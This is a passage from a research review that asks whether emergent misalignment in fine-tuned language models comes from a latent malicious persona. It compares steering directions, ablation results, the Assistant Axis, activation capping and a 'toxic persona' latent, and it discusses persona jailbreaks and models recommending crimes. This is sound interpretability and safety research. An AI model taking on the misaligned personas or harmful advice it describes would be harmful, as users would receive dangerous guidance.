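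It is less clear that the early and late directions are the same. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. That is far more alignment than chance would give in a space with thousands of dimensions, but most of the early vector is perpendicular to the late one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted evil directions from stories and from dialogues instead of descriptions of Alex. Each direction could steer the other kinds of text, but every pair had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The directions also brought out different kinds of evil. For example, sadism became very rare when the direction came from dialogues.

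The result also held up less well for evil, the trait that matters most here, in a second model, Apertus-8B. Evil directions extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had hardly any effect on the finished chat model, while those for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also didn't test whether harmful fine-tuning uses any of these directions.

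Zhang and colleagues link the pre-trained model to later misalignment more directly, though not through a persona. They used the pre-trained model's activations on a test question to predict how well aligned a fine-tuned model's answers to that question would be. These predictions, and similar ones from the chat model before harmful fine-tuning, accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment between questions. Something present before the harmful training therefore helps determine which questions get misaligned answers, but it can't be identified from these predictions because they relied on 150 random directions.

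Changing the pre-training data would be a stronger test. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pre-training data differed in its content about AI. One was trained on extra material about well-behaved AI, and another on filtered data. All four became emergently misaligned after each of three harmful fine-tunes, and their answers were about equally extreme. If the misaligned persona came mainly from stories about dangerous AI, we would expect filtering to help. The result doesn't count against a persona built from human villains, who would still be common in the remaining text.

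### What prior existence rules out

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) can't have created Nadaf's subspace. It very probably didn't create the latents that Vetter and colleagues found either, because the original models also responded to steering with them. LoRA could still influence how strongly training relies on such directions. A direction that existed before fine-tuning also isn't necessarily the main cause of the later harm. For example, 64% of the harm remained after Nadaf removed the subspace.

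Existing before the fine-tuning does not make the direction a character either. The artificial test worlds in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* contain no people, only sequences of symbols, and each task has two possible kinds of answer. A small model learned both kinds in pre-training and then learned to give the first. When further training rewarded the second kind on a single task in one domain, the model began giving it on other tasks and in other domains too. For a hard task, this change spread further if the second kind had been more common in pre-training. Pre-training can therefore leave a model with a general switch between ways of answering, which narrow training can flip, even when the data contains no character to learn.

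## Does the same direction control misalignment whatever the training data?

If harmful fine-tuning draws on one malicious character that the model already represents, different datasets should use the same direction. Models trained on bad advice seem to share one, at least when they start from the same original model. But the directions bear little resemblance to each other when one of the datasets is code. In one experiment, removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code more than tripled the misalignment rate of a model trained on bad medical advice.

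### Convergence among models trained on advice

Anna Soligo and colleagues made the main claim for a shared direction in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo's team computed a difference of means from each misaligned model's activations and found that different training datasets led to similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir add that interventions based on these directions suppressed misalignment across models. This second finding is more important, because two directions can be similar even if the part they share has little effect on behavior.

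Later work on advice datasets mostly agrees. Nadaf compared the average activation shifts in three published models trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index of how closely they line up, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matched size. His persona subspace also covered code, but he computed it from descriptions of speakers, so it doesn't show that training on insecure code moves a model in the same way.

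Haseeb and Tahir tested whether such models also share the components that produce the shift. They trained three versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice. For each version, they copied the outputs of 368 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, into the original model one head at a time. They then ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model's activations toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

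They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's while it answered questions. Misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers gave average misalignment rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. This test used only nine prompts. All three directions also came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical version had written, so the shared texts may explain some of the agreement between the rankings.

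Weckauff and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on different kinds of bad advice, including legal and security advice. For each model, they computed a direction as the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless answers. The medical direction had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with the legal and security directions, about as high as the similarities among the medical, financial and sports directions (0.65 to 0.81). But similar directions don't guarantee similar characters, since the medical model described itself as misaligned while the legal and security models described themselves as aligned.

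They also trained simple classifiers, each to recognize harmful answers from one model's activations. Each worked better than chance on every other model, including the one trained on insecure code. This is limited evidence of a shared cause, because even a well-behaved model can represent that a text is harmful. A classifier could therefore transfer between models that produce harmful text for different reasons.

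### Where the resemblance breaks down

Li and colleagues suspected that the convergence depended on a shared format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. So they computed directions for models trained on other kinds of data. One dataset, which Anders Woodruff published in 2025, consists of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these answers also causes emergent misalignment, although they are harmless. Li and colleagues also rewrote the medical and aesthetic datasets as programming tasks, in which the assistant expresses the same content in a Python function.

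| Original model | Training datasets compared | Mean cosine similarity | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
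| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and its code version | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the code version of aesthetic preferences | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model instead raised the rate to 15.28%. If the same direction controlled misalignment in both models, we would expect both ablations to lower the rate.

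The rise is harder to interpret than the low similarities, because the 0 that ablation imposes may not be neutral. If aligned answers lay at −4 along the insecure-code direction and misaligned answers at −1, setting the value to 0 would push every answer past the misaligned end, and harm could rise *because* the two models share the direction. Restoring the original model's value would avoid this problem. Li and colleagues also report the rise for only one pair of models at one layer, without a random direction for comparison.

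The low similarities might partly arise because a direction taken from an insecure-code model may be largely a direction for answering in code. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures misalignment in four models from different families, all trained on insecure code, by how often code appears in their answers to 115 non-coding prompts. Subtracting each model's direction steadily reduced that frequency.

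A direction that mostly encodes "answer in code" could still contain some malice. If it were three parts "answer in code" to one part malice, and the two parts were perpendicular, its cosine similarity with pure malice would be 1/√10, or about 0.32. Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of −0.04 between the insecure-code and medical-advice directions, so any component they share is probably small or offset by differences elsewhere.

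### Format or character?

The Qwen comparisons are particularly hard to explain with a persona. The direction from bad medical advice in prose was much closer to the direction from aesthetic preferences (0.80) than to the one from bad medical advice written as code (0.46). If the directions represented personas, we would expect the opposite. Bad medical advice should suggest much the same character whether the assistant writes it as prose or as a function, and should have less in common with a taste for out-of-tune recorders. In these comparisons, similarity depends more on the format of the data than on what it suggests about the writer.

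A supporter of the persona reading could object that rewriting the data also changes the evidence about what kind of person wrote it. When Li and colleagues rewrite insecure code as advice, in one example the assistant tells the user that tightening a web-address check would be "unnecessary fussiness". The original code has the same flaw but gives no sign of the writer's attitude toward it. Similarly, a function that returns a wrong answer about blood donation may suggest a careless programmer rather than someone who enjoys misleading patients.

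The format also changed how much misalignment the training caused. Data in code format led to less misalignment than data with the same content in advice format, with an average drop of 52.5%. Training on advice may carry over better to the test questions, which are also ordinary chat. The difference could also come from surface features such as length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the training answers largely explained why a small number of aligned examples seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could become misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Rewriting advice as code also changes its length, and low coherence scores for answers in code may have further reduced the measured misalignment rates in the format comparison.

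*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* separates the effects of topic and task by training on 12 narrow datasets, none involving code, that combine three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread more easily between topics than between tasks, and it was usually highest when the test used the task from training. Models trained to give bad advice also tutored badly, and those trained to tutor badly also gave bad advice, perhaps because both tasks let the assistant tell the user what to do.

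We would expect this pattern if training strengthened a particular kind of output. We would expect it less if training produced a character who wants to harm people, since such a character could also write misleading summaries. But some requests leave less room for harm, so a malicious character might also do less harm in summaries than in advice. Prompts that a judge model rated as offering more opportunity for a coherent misaligned answer did receive more such answers.

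### Does harm fade with distance from the training data?

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, which is strongest on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training prompts. To measure similarity, they run the original model on all the training prompts, record a middle-layer activation at each prompt's last token and average these activations into a centroid *c*. The distance of a test prompt with activation *a* is:

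*d* = 1 − cos(*a*, *c*)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, so a larger *d* means the prompt is less like the training data. The calculation uses only the original model, so it can predict where harm will appear before any harmful training.

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They chose these from a sample of 2,000, keeping the prompts to which a small model gave evil answers when instructed to be evil. A judge model scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evilness from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, divided them into bins of at most 20 and averaged the scores within each bin. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so bins closer to the training data tended to have higher evilness scores. In the original models,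 the correlation was only −0.07.

The relationship appears across many layers, although −0.73 comes from the best layer in each case. Averaging scores in bins of 20 also makes the relationship look much stronger than it would for single prompts, because it removes most of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If evilness depends linearly on distance and everything else is independent noise, a correlation of about −0.23 across single prompts would produce −0.73 across bins. Distance would then account for only about 5% of the variation between prompts.

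For the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended. Distance may therefore partly measure how much freedom a prompt gives the model, which could make a harmful answer more likely. Li and colleagues found no strong link between distance and open-endedness for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the result there. Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support for the general idea that closeness to the training data matters. They found that fine-tuning shifted a model's activations on test and training prompts more similarly when those activations had overlapped more in the original model.

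Li and colleagues also found that tiny changes to a prompt can greatly change how evil a model's answers are. They made 200 versions of each of the eight standard questions by adding one or a few random tokens at the end, and averaged the evilness scores of 30 answers to each version. These averages had a typical spread of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. The usual misalignment direction predicted the changes fairly well in one model (a correlation of 0.69), weakly in another (0.34) and not at all in a third (−0.06). A direction fitted to each fine-tuned model's evilness scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. So even within a single model, the usual direction can miss much of what determines whether an answer is harmful.

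### Comparison with a prompted evil character

To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues compared four models trained on insecure code with the original models playing an evil character. They produced the character by instructing the model to be evil and, separately, by showing it eight examples of evil answers. They used all 2,000 sampled prompts because they had built the smaller set using evil instructions. The table shows the correlation between distance from the insecure-code data and evilness.

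| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a prompted persona, which they say shows no trend with distance from the training data. The average correlation under the evil instruction is close to zero, but only because strong correlations of opposite sign cancel out. Olmo's correlation is almost the same whether it was fine-tuned or instructed to be evil, so it doesn't distinguish emergent misalignment from a prompted persona in that model. When Gemma was instructed to be evil, it became more evil with distance from the training data.

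Olmo also shows opposite trends for the two kinds of prompting, although both are supposed to produce an evil character, so there is no typical pattern for a prompted character to compare the fine-tuned models with. The Gemma figures also depend on the distance measure. All of Gemma's activations point in nearly the same direction, and switching from cosine distance to straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation for the version trained on insecure code.

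A more basic problem with the comparison is that an instruction to be evil is present in every conversation and applies equally to poems, recipes and code. A fine-tuned model has no such instruction, so how strongly it shows the character may depend on the user's prompt. On the persona selection model, the conversation further narrows the distribution over personas, so we would expect harm to fade as prompts become less like the training data.

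A fairer comparison would use models trained on an explicit character in a narrow domain. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two models on answers that an evil character would give to questions about health, careers or car maintenance. The models also expressed the trait outside their training domain. If harm faded with distance from that domain in these models too, the fading would not be evidence against a character.

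### Vectors from different research groups

Hunter's *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a draft posted on an online forum, compares six steering vectors from misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three came from models Turner's group trained on bad financial, sports and medical advice, and one came from a medical model Andy Arditi trained independently. The other two came from models Hunter trained, one on helpful answers full of profanity and one on malicious answers.

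The two medical vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85, so training by different groups can produce similar directions. But the profanity vector's similarities to the two medical vectors were −0.24 and −0.21, and the malicious vector's were −0.08 and −0.13. Hunter takes this as evidence of several independent mechanisms.

Hunter also found that the medical vectors differ from the financial and sports ones, with similarities that seem to be below about 0.2. This conflicts with the much higher similarities that Weckauff and colleagues found between the same kinds of advice. The method may explain the difference. Hunter subtracted activations on neutral prompts from those on harmful prompts, rather than comparing aligned and misaligned answers, and chose the best layer separately for each model. Vectors from different layers can look dissimilar even if the models work in the same way.

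Hunter also steered each group's models with the other group's vectors. Hunter's vectors increased misalignment in the models from Turner's group by 57 to 64% as much as in their source models, but vectors from Turner's group were only 12 to 15% as effective on Hunter's models as on their own. Financial vectors did not increase misalignment in the profanity model, and medical vectors did not increase it in the malicious model.

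The asymmetry might come from the training procedure, as Hunter suggests, or from the kind of data. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because all the advice models in the transfer test came from one group and the other two models came from Hunter. The target models were also already misaligned at different rates, which left some of them less room for an increase. Still, the profanity vector raised misalignment in advice models despite its low cosine similarity to their own vectors, so low similarity doesn't show that a direction has no effect in another model.

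### Could different data bring out different characters?

If a direction found with one harmful dataset fails to control misalignment caused by another, that is evidence against a single evil persona that all harmful datasets bring out along the same direction. The failure is easier to explain if the direction represents a type of behavior, since it should then transfer best between datasets that teach similar output. But the persona explanation doesn't require every dataset to bring out the same persona. A model might represent a reckless adviser, a saboteur and a foul-mouthed cynic along different directions.

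This reply is only useful if we can say in advance which datasets should bring out which character. Otherwise any two directions that fail to match could count as two characters. Raters could read the training data, without knowing about the resulting models, and judge what sort of person would have written it. Datasets should then lead to similar directions only if they suggest the same character, whether or not they share a format. Li and colleagues' medical and aesthetic data seem to contradict this prediction, unless raters thought that bad medical advice and odd musical taste came from the same sort of person.

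Another reply is that one character exists throughout but appears only in contexts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues show that misalignment can be this selective. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, the misalignment rate was below 0.4% on the standard questions and 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings. They suggest that models can learn "conditional personas".

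Su and colleagues make a similar distinction between a lasting disposition and its visible expression. In their experiments, a trigger such as a rare word brought out a malicious character that was otherwise nearly absent. But they trained the model on 500 malicious examples with the trigger and 500 harmless ones without it. A model that had only learned to switch between two kinds of answer would behave the same way, so the experiments show that harmful behavior can stay hidden, but not that a character produces it.

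The idea of a hidden character can be tested on Li and colleagues' models. The standard questions may be too far from an insecure-code model's training context for the character to appear clearly. Researchers could instead compare the model's misaligned answers to prompts that ask for Python strings with aligned answers in the same format, so that the difference doesn't simply represent code. If both models have the same character, the resulting direction should resemble the one from a medical model tested on prompts close to medical advice. Resetting either model's activations along the other's direction to their original values should also reduce harm, and more than the same change along a random direction.

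The researchers would have to choose the contexts before looking at the results, perhaps using Li and colleagues' distance measure. If transfer still failed, the two models would probably not share a character that works through a common direction. Someone could still defend the persona reading by proposing another context in which the character might appear, but they would have to give up the prediction.

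## Does steering only push the model back to ordinary answers?

Subtracting a misalignment direction can make a misaligned model behave well again, but so might anything that makes its answers more ordinary. A chat model usually replies in a plain, helpful way, and both a plan to rob a bank and a limerick are departures from that. On the generic-suppression hypothesis, subtracting the direction makes every kind of unusual output less likely, including harmful answers. If that is right, we can't infer from the improvement whether a malicious character caused the misbehavior.

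The hypothesis that steering only pushes the model back to ordinary answers could explain much of why steering stops harmful behavior, because researchers can also stop it by strengthening the ordinary assistant. The hypothesis is much worse at explaining why steering can make a normal model harmful. Pushing a normal model away from ordinary answers mostly makes it whimsical or theatrical, while adding a misalignment direction makes it recommend crimes.

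### What should happen to harmless oddities?

Suppose we score each answer on how unusual it is and how malicious it is. A villainous answer scores (3, 3) and a whimsical poem scores (3, 0). Suppose also that an answer is harmful only if both scores are above 1, because a standard helpful reply can contain little malice. The table shows the effect of ablating each of three directions.

| Ablated direction | Villainous answer | Whimsical poem |
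|---|---|---|
| Unusualness: (1, 0) | (0, 3), not harmful | (0, 0), no longer whimsical |
| Malice: (0, 1) | (3, 0), odd but harmless | (3, 0), unchanged |
| Both equally: (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0), ordinary | (1.5, −1.5), less whimsical |

All three ablations stop the harm, so we have to use the poem rather than the misalignment rate to distinguish them. The last row is probably the most realistic. If ordinary answers are at (0, 0), a difference of means between villainous and ordinary answers points along (1, 1). We should therefore expect some loss of whimsy even if the model represents malice separately, so the size of the loss matters.

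If removing the direction only pushes the model back to ordinary answers, it should make a nonsense poem more ordinary about as much as it reduces harmful advice. Asking the model to play a villain is a less informative test, because the performance should also suffer if the direction controls a misbehaving persona. A better test compares the villain with an equally theatrical but kind character, such as a friendly wizard. If both start to sound like a plain assistant, the direction is generic. If only the villain does, the direction has something to do with villainy or harmful content.

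### Strengthening the assistant

Wang and colleagues searched for latents whose activity rises after training on bad advice. In a study published in December 2025, OpenAI instead tested the 1,000 latents whose activity falls most. OpenAI added each latent's direction to misaligned versions of GPT-4o, at every token and at one fixed strength, and found that several directions made the models behave well again.

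The ten most effective directions have little to do with morality. Five respond to explanations or advice, two to the answers in question-and-answer text, and the other three to sad news, quotations in official announcements, and formal documents.

The strongest is latent #-1, whose activity fell the most. Adding its direction brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Incoherence also stayed below 1%, whereas the other re-aligning latents made answers less coherent. Several observations link latent #-1 to the assistant's usual way of answering:

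- It is most active on the marker that opens an assistant reply, and no other latent is as active there.
- It is slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on many tokens of the reply.
- The web pages that activate it most contain instructions and consumer explanations, in a tone that reminded OpenAI of ChatGPT.
- Subtracting its direction gave answers that GPT-5 described as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", while adding it gave "clear, neutral, practical advice".

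The last observation supports the idea that steering only suppresses misalignment generically. A single direction that moves answers between whimsical and plain also stops misalignment, though it has nothing to do with harm. But adding latent #-1 could work by restoring ordinary answers, while subtracting latent #10, the "toxic persona", could work by removing something specifically malicious.

Vetter and colleagues found similar latents in smaller open models. In Llama, they raised a latent associated with claims about being an assistant, and misalignment after training on bad medical advice fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, raising a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered it from 27.5% to 1.3%.

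Steering toward honesty also reduces misalignment, though less effectively. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on risky financial advice, which gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time. Steering it with an honesty direction taken from the original model lowered this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method. So there are many ways to reduce misalignment, and most of them don't involve a villainous persona.

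Vetter and colleagues also subtracted a Gemma 3 latent that responds to requests for a particular role, tone or style. The words it promotes include "poem" and "emoji", but also "sarcastic" and "scathing". At the best steering strength, subtracting it lowered misalignment from 35.0% to 12.5% in the medical model, from 25.4% to 12.5% in the legal one and from 27.1% to 11.3% in the security one. We would expect this if the misaligned answers depend partly on a general ability to adopt unusual voices. Subtracting the latent for "evil" and "uncensored" personas lowered misalignment further in the medical and security models (to 5.4% and 6.3%) but less in the legal one (to 16.3%).

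OpenAI also found that many of the best re-aligning latents could barely misalign the original GPT-4o when subtracted, while the misaligned persona latents, including #10, could both misalign the original model and re-align a misaligned one. OpenAI takes this to mean that the persona latents drive misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it. The asymmetry is evidence against the simplest form of generic suppression, in which harmful and ordinary answers are opposite ends of one scale, because moving away from the ordinary end should then cause harm.

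But re-aligning a model may just be easier than misaligning it, because post-training taught it to give ordinary answers. In that case, steering latent #10 in reverse works because almost any change that favors ordinary answers would. The asymmetry would then be another reason to give little weight to the finding that steering can turn the misbehavior off.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model has moved from its default role. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which they had fine-tuned to be misaligned. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five system prompts. For each role, they discarded the answers that didn't express it and averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector. The Assistant Axis is the average activation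 of the model answering as itself, minus the average vector for the roles it fully adopted.

A model high on this axis is close to its usual assistant role. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant are near that end, while bard, ghost and hermit are near the other. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant end, the models became more likely to present themselves as someone else. Qwen, for example, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to writing mystical, poetic prose.

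To keep a model near its default role, they used "activation capping", which sets a minimum position τ along the axis. For an axis *v* of length 1:

*h* → *h* − min(*h·v* − τ, 0)*v*

Unlike ordinary steering, capping changes only activations whose component along *v* is below the minimum τ. If *v* = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (0.5, 3) becomes (2, 3), while (5, 3) is unchanged. Lu and colleagues applied capping to 8 neighboring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, and tested it on jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone who would agree to harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

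None of those tests measures fiction or playful writing, so they can't show whether capping also suppresses harmless unusual behavior. One conversation suggests that capping doesn't always remove a role entirely. Capped Qwen still agreed to play an information broker who deals in insider tips, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

Distance from the Assistant end of the axis can't fully explain harmful answers, because the particular role also matters. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. Roles further from the Assistant end led to more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from that end, and the demon role led to more harmful answers.

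An exploratory project posted on an online forum applied the same kind of measurement to emergently misaligned models. Most of the change was a single shift shared by all roles, which also appeared in a fine-tuned model that stayed aligned. In the misaligned models, the assistant role often moved further than the others. Within each model family, the versions where it moved furthest tended to be the most misaligned, though there were only three to five fine-tuned versions per family. The axis turned just as much in one control model that was incoherent but not misaligned, so a large change in the assistant role can occur without misalignment.

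### Why would a normal model become harmful?

Generic suppression is weakest as an explanation for experiments that start from a well-behaved model. Subtracting latent #-1 produces whimsy, and steering away from the Assistant end produces invented biographies and mystical prose, but adding latent #10 makes most of GPT-4o's answers misaligned. A push away from ordinary answers doesn't explain that misalignment.

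Disturbing the model is also not enough to make it misaligned. In Nadaf's experiments, steering along random directions produced no misaligned answers at strengths that left the text coherent. As a more demanding control, Vetter and colleagues steered each model with 50 latents chosen at random from the 200 whose activity had risen most after harmful training. They measured the highest misalignment rate each latent reached while answers stayed coherent. In the three models for which they report averages, this rate averaged 0.06 to 0.20% for the random latents and 2.2 to 4.6% for the latents they had picked by description. So even steering along a direction that harmful training strengthens usually does not make a model harmful.

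Adding the direction might introduce something specifically harmful, while subtracting it only restores ordinary answers. This combination of the two explanations would fit most of the evidence, and it would weaken the case for the persona reading, which uses subtraction to show that the fine-tuned model's own harmful behavior depends on the direction. If subtraction works for generic reasons, other evidence is needed to show that dependence.

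Nadaf has some evidence of this kind. After he removed the overlap between his persona subspace and the assistant direction, ablating the subspace during training still prevented misalignment. His result therefore doesn't depend on the assistant direction, although a single direction may not capture everything that makes an answer ordinary. In his main experiment, misalignment was zero on all 83 test questions, and average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3. Nadaf notes that a general improvement in alignment would produce the same uniform drop, so generic suppression remains possible.

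### Is the ordinary assistant a persona too?

A defender of the persona reading could accept all this and reply that "ordinary answers" are the answers of another character. In the persona selection model, the Assistant is also a persona, so pushing a model back to ordinary answers means restoring that persona. OpenAI calls latent #-1 the "assistant persona" and speculates that training a model to adopt any other persona suppresses the default one.

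The reply still explains the misbehavior in terms of personas, but it replaces the claim that training brought out a villain with the claim that training weakened the assistant. That leaves open whether a villain, several characters or no character at all took the assistant's place.

Losing the assistant also doesn't seem to be enough to cause the harm. If it were, subtracting the assistant latents from GPT-4o should make it about as harmful as training on bad advice does, but subtracting many of them barely makes it more harmful. OpenAI thinks harmful training both strengthens misaligned personas and weakens the helpful one. This explanation fits the evidence better than losing the assistant alone, but it relies on interpreting latents such as #10 as personas.

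Evidence for an assistant persona has to meet the same standard as evidence for a villain persona. Latent #-1 responds to explanatory text and to the start of a reply, so it could represent a way of answering without any aims or self-image. The Assistant Axis looks more like a character. Lu and colleagues took it from chat models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, which had no assistant training. Steering toward the Assistant end made the base models complete sentences such as "My job is to" with more supportive, professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and describe themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues doubt, however, that a single direction captures everything about the Assistant.

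A model may be able to adopt another character without losing the assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B answering as itself, playing four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and writing stories. Several latents that produce assistant-like behavior stayed active during role-play. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every role. These latents were mostly inactive for characters in stories. A misaligned model might likewise be an assistant playing a villain while keeping many of its usual behaviors.

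Another possibility is that training damages the model's ability to represent characters in general. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, researchers had models fill in a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest possible rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers also became less consistent when it played the same character repeatedly. Fine-tuning on secure code caused some of this damage, but insecure code caused more. If the model gets worse at representing every character, including the assistant, then restoring the assistant need not involve removing a villainous persona.

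### Has anyone run the test?

No one appears to have published an experiment that removes a misalignment direction from a misaligned model and measures what happens to its harmless oddities. Danilov and colleagues came closest, but they used an ordinary model. They identified 11 latents that make text more vivid and story-like. Subtracting these latents brought back the assistant's manner in role-play and fiction. The model would comment on how to play a character instead of playing it, or open a story with the assistant's usual preamble.

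One of the two latents studied most closely was active in every story but in only 4.3% of default conversations. In that 4.3%, the user had often expressed strong emotion, and the model sometimes replied with stage directions or other theatrical language. Subtracting the latent made these replies more ordinary, so removing a direction can make odd answers plain even when they are harmless. It is still unknown whether subtracting latent #10 or other misalignment directions has the same effect.

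A proper test would subtract a misalignment direction from a misaligned model at the strength that stops the harm. Researchers would then ask for whimsical poems and for role-play as a friendly wizard and as a villain, and have judges score each without knowing which answers came from the steered model. They could repeat the test with latent #-1, which should make all three more ordinary.

Researchers should compare each steered character with the same model's performance of that character before steering. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models play characters less faithfully the less moral those characters are, and that models with stronger safety training do especially badly. Comparing the steered villain directly with the steered wizard would therefore exaggerate steering's effect on the villain.

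*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found in three models that steering one behavior significantly changed between a third and a half of the other behaviors tested. The most common side effect was a shift between elaborate and terse answers. A steered model might write a duller poem simply because it writes less, so the test should also include unrelated directions that shorten answers by a similar amount. If steering along those directions made the poems just as dull, the loss of whimsy would not be evidence that the misalignment direction works by restoring ordinary answers.

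## Does the direction represent a character, or a tone and a kind of behavior?

Adding latent #10 makes GPT-4o recommend crimes. A general push away from ordinary answers doesn't explain that, so the direction must represent something more specific. It could be a malicious character, a crude tone, or a tendency to recommend harmful things. Steering can't easily distinguish these, because they would all lead to harmful answers. The evidence for a character therefore comes mostly from what activates the direction when nobody is steering.

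That evidence suggests that latent #10 represents something like malicious speech, often by a disreputable speaker. It doesn't yet show that the latent represents a character with its own aims and view of itself.

### What activates latent #10

Wang and colleagues give five reasons for calling latent #10 a "toxic persona", and only the last comes from steering:

- In ordinary documents, it is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters.
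- In real chats, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), on the answers to them, and on passages that users had themselves called offensive.
- Among jailbreaks, it is most active on those that give the assistant a new personality.
- Its direction lies closest to the vectors the model uses to output words such as "killing", "attackers" and "executions".
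- GPT-4o sounds like a comically evil character when steered with it.

The published examples are more ambiguous than this list. In one of the top documents, two wartime airmen joke about firing into mansions. Another is a satirical history of Texas that makes light of slavery. The third is a news report about an award for sexist remarks, which quotes a slogan about rape that won students the top prize. If the latent represented the writer's character, that report should hardly activate it, because its writer doesn't endorse the slogan. The latent might still represent the people quoted, because a model has to keep track of every speaker in a text. But it might equally represent offensive speech, whoever produces it.

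The jailbreak result is the best evidence for a character. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 harmless instructions, and had a judge model mark the prompts that describe a "transgressive" persona in detail. The latent's peak activity was higher in a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than in a harmless instruction about 96% of the time, and higher than in another kind of jailbreak about 93% of the time. Since the other jailbreaks also try to get forbidden answers, the latent must respond to more than that attempt.

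But the judge's category combines a persona with rule-breaking, and the comparison includes no detailed descriptions of kind characters. Length could also matter, because a detailed persona takes many words to describe, and the highest value among many tokens tends to exceed the highest among a few. It would help to compare persona jailbreaks with equally long descriptions of kind people, and with equally long demands for forbidden content that don't mention a character.

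Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people. Some of the resulting models gave rambling answers that a judge scored as misaligned, such as advice to urinate on your own lawn to assert dominance over a neighbor. Latent #10 was not very active in these models, so it does not simply track what the judge scores as misaligned. This low activity is consistent with the latent representing a malicious character, but also with it representing malicious content, because these answers were less malicious than those of models trained on synthetic bad advice.

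### The other nine latents

Few of the other latents that steer GPT-4o toward misalignment look like characters.

| Latent | Label | Texts that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | Reports of what people said sarcastically |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic exchanges |
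| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down what happens |
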